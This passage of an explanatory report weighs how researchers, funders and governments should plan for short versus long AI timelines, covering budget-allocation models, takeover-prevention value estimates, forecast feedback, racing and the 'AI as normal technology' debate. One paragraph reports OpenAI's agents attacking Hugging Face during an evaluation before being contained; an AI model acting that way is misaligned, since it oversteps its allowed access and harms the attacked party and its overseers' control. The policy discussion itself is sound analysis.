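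The main reply is that people can target work on short timelines more precisely. Multiplier, which draws on Greenblatt's arguments, points out that if timelines are short, planners probably already know which companies and countries will build the AI, roughly how they will build it and which politicians will be in charge. Someone preparing for 2045 has to guess at all of these. Forethought adds that safety researchers now have close ties to the leading AI companies, but could lose those ties if governments take over the projects or China takes the lead.

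Both sides can be right, because a person's influence under short timelines depends on what they can do right away. An engineer who already works on monitoring at a leading AI company may never have more influence than she has now. A funder who wants to set up a new institute may have almost none, because the institute would still be hiring when advanced AI arrived.

### What preventing a takeover is worth

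Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover does less good if a handful of people then seize power. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming no AI takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes in how society settles on its values.

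| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

For 2027, Taylor gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values end up in charge, while MacAskill gives 16%. They still agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates. They think a sudden takeoff in 2027 makes it easier for a few people to take control, while a later date makes it more likely that China leads, which they consider worse for the future. By their figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

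They don't fully trust these numbers. Before making the estimates, they had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and they say that the same exercise on another day could have put 2027 first. Taylor's four factors for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. An adjustment of 30–50% is small compared with the more than thousandfold difference in Cotton-Barratt's result between the lowest and highest guesses.

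The type of work probably matters more. Taylor and MacAskill favour focusing on timelines of two to ten years for work on preventing AI takeover, nearer the short end for people who can start at once and nearer the long end for funders. They tentatively recommend focusing on timelines of ten years or more for work on other risks, such as an AI-enabled coup. That work is useful only if AI doesn't take over, which they think is more likely if timelines are longer.

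### Dividing a field's effort

A simple model turns these judgements into shares of a budget. Like Cotton-Barratt's formula, it assumes that each doubling of effort in a world brings the same gain. An extra unit of effort is then worth the world's probability times its leverage, divided by the effort already going into it. The best division makes this value equal across worlds, because otherwise moving effort to a world where it is higher would improve the result. Each world's share is then proportional to its probability times its leverage. The numbers below are invented.

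| World | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Best share | Best share if short-world leverage is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | 32% | 14% |
| Medium | 45% | 2 | 0.90 | 49% | 62% |
| Long | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 19% | 24% |

The share of effort that should go to the short-timelines world depends heavily on its leverage, which is also the hardest number to estimate. With a leverage of 3, that world gets a share well above its 20% probability, and with a leverage of 1 it gets less. It doesn't get most of the effort in either case.

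For a whole field, the leverage figure should cover only differences other than neglect, such as how precisely people can aim their work and how much good success would do. The model already makes effort more valuable where there is less of it, so a planner who set leverage at 3 because hardly anyone works on worlds with short timelines would be counting neglect twice.

Multiplier does a similar calculation with Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will come. Compared with work aimed at 2029–2036, it gives work aimed at the period before 2029 three times the leverage, and work aimed at later years a third of the leverage. This raises the weight on the period before 2029 from 15% to 44%. The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at "CG", presumably Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Multiplier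 says they may be totally wrong. If work aimed at the period before 2029 had twice the leverage instead, and work aimed at later years had half, the weight would be 32%.

The model's biggest omission is work that helps in several worlds. Suppose a robust project is half as useful in each of the three worlds as work tailored to that world. An hour spent on it does as much as half an hour of tailored work in each world, or an hour and a half in total. At the best division of effort, an hour of tailored work is worth the same in every world, so the robust project beats tailored work for any one world as long as it is more than a third as useful in each. With the leverage of 3, it would be worth putting the whole budget into a project that was half as useful.

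A field may therefore gain more from finding projects that help under both short and long timelines than from arguing about whether the probability of short timelines is 14% or 32%. Sarma and colleagues say that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Similarly, Forethought says that researchers who prepare for 2027 can move to other problems if short timelines turn out to be wrong. But it thinks that delaying some long-term work would do harm. Its examples of work that suits longer timelines include supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need a decade to reach important ones, and building up AI safety research in China.

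### One person's choice

A field can divide its effort among all three worlds, but most people can do only one main job at a time, so they should consider what the field is already doing as well as the best division. Suppose 1,000 people work in a field and the first set of shares in the table is right, so that about 320 of them should be preparing for the short world. If 500 already are, with 350 on the medium world and 150 on the long one, the next person does about twice as much good by preparing for either of the longer worlds as by preparing for the short one, even though leverage is highest in the short world. A field can end up with too many people on the short world in this way if everyone reads the same argument for short timelines and acts on it separately.

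A person's skills can change the answer. In that example, someone who is three times as productive at work aimed at short timelines should still do that work. An engineer at a leading AI company and a school-leaver could agree on every probability and still be right to prepare for different dates, because the engineer can act this month and the school-leaver needs years of training first.

Multiplier works through the case of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree would make her 40% more effective until 2036, but she would miss two years of work. On Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance alone, taking the degree scores about 63 points and skipping it about 60. With the threefold leverage for work before 2029, taking it scores about 61 and skipping it about 87. By the same rough calculation, skipping the degree is better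 whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. A small difference in leverage can therefore change the decision, even though nobody knows the leverage to within a factor of two.

Ord, by contrast, gives an example that favors longer-term work. He had thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he forecasts only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Short-term work on AI safety may still deserve extra weight because it is more neglected. Even so, people's best options are often several times better than their next best, so he guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to have an effect remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

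In an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. Funders can balance their work more easily than individuals because they can support a rapid-response team and a ten-year research programme in the same year. If they also published how much they spend on each horizon, Ord could check whether people working on AI risk are really betting on early arrival, and someone choosing a career could see which horizon has too few people.

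## What short-horizon planning can cost

A common reason for leaning towards short timelines, even within a balanced portfolio, is that preparing too little seems much worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with more coherent strategies may pull ahead. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, they argue, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has only paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which it could use anyway.

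This compares the worst result of preparing too little with the mildest kind of preparing too much. A licensing scheme that keeps small companies out of the AI market for 20 years is also over-preparation, and it could do a lot of damage.

Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Hasty rules can protect the largest companies. For example, compliance that costs £2 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in £20 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in £5 million. Rules may also discourage open models or stop people from using AI for defence. Officials probably give these drawbacks too little weight, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, whereas a disaster makes it obvious who failed to prepare.

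The asymmetry can also justify almost any precaution. Suppose a disaster would cost £10 trillion. A £1 billion measure then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in 10,000. Nobody can measure so small a change, so supporters of any measure can claim it. But the measure might equally raise the chance by one in 10,000. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that the effects of AI policy are uncertain in direction as well as size. For instance, if only a few companies may build advanced models, only their researchers have the access that some safety research needs. The size of a disaster therefore doesn't justify a measure when nobody knows whether the measure would raise or lower the risk.

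The case for preparing early is stronger for measures that are unlikely to backfire. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared would do far more harm than building a testing centre too early. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to build the capacity to oversee it, because that takes years. Britain's failure to fully implement the lessons of Exercise Cygnus also suggests that governments can easily prepare too little.

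### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can help bring about the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

Moore's law is the best-documented precedent. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry later used the trend as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, so chip designers and their suppliers could plan for the same dates. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with the trend.

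The precedent only partly fits AI. A chip company could see the next step on the curve and work towards it, but engineers can't work out what to build next from a forecast of AGI in 2027. Money can buy more computing power and experiments, but these won't make up for a method that doesn't work. A popular forecast might therefore bring AGI forward by a year or two if current methods are nearly good enough, and do little if they aren't.

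This feedback also makes investment harder to interpret as a signal. If forecasts of short timelines attract investment, a forecaster who shortens her timeline because spending has risen may partly be reacting to her own earlier work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, so they can make the same mistakes.

A scenario can have the opposite effect if it frightens people into preventing what it describes. Axios reports that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, and its authors have since used their audience to call for a much slower approach to superintelligence. Nobody has shown that reading it changed what Vance did. Large companies were planning to automate AI research anyway, so the story probably affected the pace of development much less than they did.

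### Does a short deadline start a race?

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND attribute racing to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A near date alone gives a government little reason to race, but scenarios with a fast takeoff encourage the expectation of a lasting advantage. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals 30 months of ordinary research, and catching up looks hopeless.

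Players in Two Moonshots who believed in a lasting lead were more willing to risk a crisis with China, as this account predicts. But belief in imminent AI has also led people to ask for a slowdown. Scientific American reports that Anthropic, which thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors, wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest, and a few months earlier it had stopped pledging to pause when a rival is close behind. A company can therefore see short timelines as a reason for a collective pause without pausing on its own.

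None of this isolates the effect of publishing a scenario, because nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone without *AI 2027*. To get closer, researchers could give officials one of four briefings, in which AGI is either two or fifteen years away and the winner's lead either lasts or soon disappears, and then ask each official to choose between racing and negotiating. If the length of the lead affected their choices more than the date of AGI, scenario writers could keep their short timelines and focus on making clear how uncertain the winner's advantage is.

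Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict progress. A government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to sabotage whoever is first. But new military defences may take longer to build than a short timeline allows.

### When the named year passes

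In the invented forecast near the start, AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028. If 2027 passes without AGI, the chance for 2028 rises to about 22% (20 ÷ 90). The forecaster should then be slightly more concerned about the coming year, unless slow progress during 2027 gives her a reason to expect later dates. But someone who remembers only "they said 2027" will probably stop listening to her once that year has passed.

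AI forecasters already have a poor reputation. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who studied 95 predictions and found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had failed. Public opinion also shifts on very little evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their work after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange because their argument for slow change doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

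Sarma and colleagues regard revised forecasts as a healthy sign and say the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little operationally. That is fair for a government hiring technical experts, but the three years matter a great deal to anyone who cancelled a two-year project because it would finish too late.

Specific dates can also earn credibility. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 post "eerily accurate", though Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Nobody could have praised or corrected a vague post in this way. The two results suggest that readers of a dated scenario should trust its technical predictions more than its predictions about society.

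### What individuals give up

An organisation can prepare for several AI timelines and absorb a wrong guess about one of them, but a person has only one career and one pension, so the same mistake can affect much of her life. Suppose a 30-year-old expects AI to make money meaningless and stops saving her usual £5,000 a year for five years. If her investments would have grown by 5% a year after inflation, she will have about £119,000 less at 65.

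Training is harder to value because a student chooses once, and forecasts can change every few months during the course. Someone who turned down a two-year degree in September 2025 because of *AI 2027* would have had reason to regret it four months later, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, and turning the degree down looked sensible again.

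Good evidence on how many people make such choices is hard to find. Ord's change of mind about writing another book is one anecdote, but he is an established philosopher who could be wrong without serious harm, so his experience is a weak guide to that of students or people with small savings. People who guess wrong may also be less willing to talk about it than people who guess right.

People who think short timelines are likely can reasonably answer that waiting has drawbacks too, as in the master's degree example. But a student might be able to defer her place for a year, and she can take a job without emptying her pension.

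### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to more than these side effects. They think people who plan around imminent superintelligence misunderstand how technology changes the world. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound, but Narayanan told Persuasion that the effects will take decades, not months.

They argue that several slow stages separate a new capability from its effects. A company first has to turn a model into a product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. By their account, hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. A cleverer model wouldn't fix that, because many institutions would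 have to change together.

They therefore expect 2027 to look much like 2025, and they decline to write a rival scenario for 2035 or 2045. They think scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who already share the assumptions in *AI 2027*.

They also distrust the probabilities that short-timeline planners use. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate her odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or models for an AI catastrophe, so estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

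This is a serious problem for any calculation that allocates 32% of a budget to short timelines. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing makes sense only if it thinks the risk is very small. Narayanan and Kapoor face the same problem. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and their advice depends on superintelligence being unlikely for now.

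#### Resilience or emergency powers

Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can misuse a model without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

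Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it does the following:

- restricts people before any harm has occurred
- burdens companies that didn't cause the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making law

Their main example is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would hide from the police. It eventually gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also argue that restrictions on AI gain only a few months, because open models trail the best closed ones by about that long.

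They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their weak points, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures would help against human attackers even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

Resilience also takes time to build. It needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all this. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. If restrictions gave a hospital six more months, it could use them to fix its systems, so a government with little time may need both restrictions and resilience.

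#### The replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of the argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems without aligning them. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual case for faster adoption, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that slow its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The two sides therefore disagree most about what happens when AI takes over AI research, because that doesn't require institutions such as hospitals or airports to change their procedures.

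The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that a technology will stay like earlier ones. It then argues that the West must keep control of AI and mustn't slow its defences while adversaries advance. This is only one post, but it shows how easily a belief that AI is exceptional becomes an argument for competing.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene, and that a system would have to prove itself reliable before anyone trusted it with important decisions. However, OpenAI contained the agents, and stronger defenses of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have kept them out.

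In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct until some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.7. That is a reason to watch for a discontinuity, but a speed-up of that size is still far from one.

### Where the two groups agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

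The statement uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI arriving within the decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed on several policies:

- AI companies should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI.
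- Nobody should give today's AI systems control of critical infrastructure.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company.

Both groups thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though *AI 2027* only barely agreed. This shared forecast lasted only a year. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The groups' shared policies survived this change because they did not depend on the date.

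But agreement hasn't led to much action. Six months after the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. If even these measures stall, settling the argument about timelines may not be what governments need most.

### Keeping the costs down

CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* offers 20 policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios, and warns against betting heavily on a single scenario. An organisation that starts with policies like these can wait for better evidence before taking steps it might regret.

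Those later steps should be reversible in practice as well as on paper. A parliament can repeal a licensing law in a week, but the small companies that closed because of it won't reopen. The same problem applies to Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to encourage open models while staying ready to change course. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so a change of course would affect only models released later.

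Expiry dates on rules help when a government acts before it has good evidence. *Import AI 456* discusses "radical optionality", an approach to regulation meant to keep a government's options open. One drawback is that agencies might skip public consultation on some rules, which would make those rules less democratically legitimate. Its proponents also fear that governments will abuse control over AI, so they don't recommend a large expansion of emergency powers. A rule made without consultation could lapse after six months unless the agency has consulted the public by then. The law should also specify what evidence would justify renewing a rule, since legislators may otherwise renew it out of habit.

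Publishing a probability with a scenario takes almost no effort. On the first page, the writers could state that they see a 20% chance of AI automating most AI research by the end of 2027, and describe what they would expect for 2028 if it doesn't. A minister would then have less reason to dismiss them after an uneventful year, and a student thinking of leaving university could see that the writers put an 80% chance on it not happening by that date.
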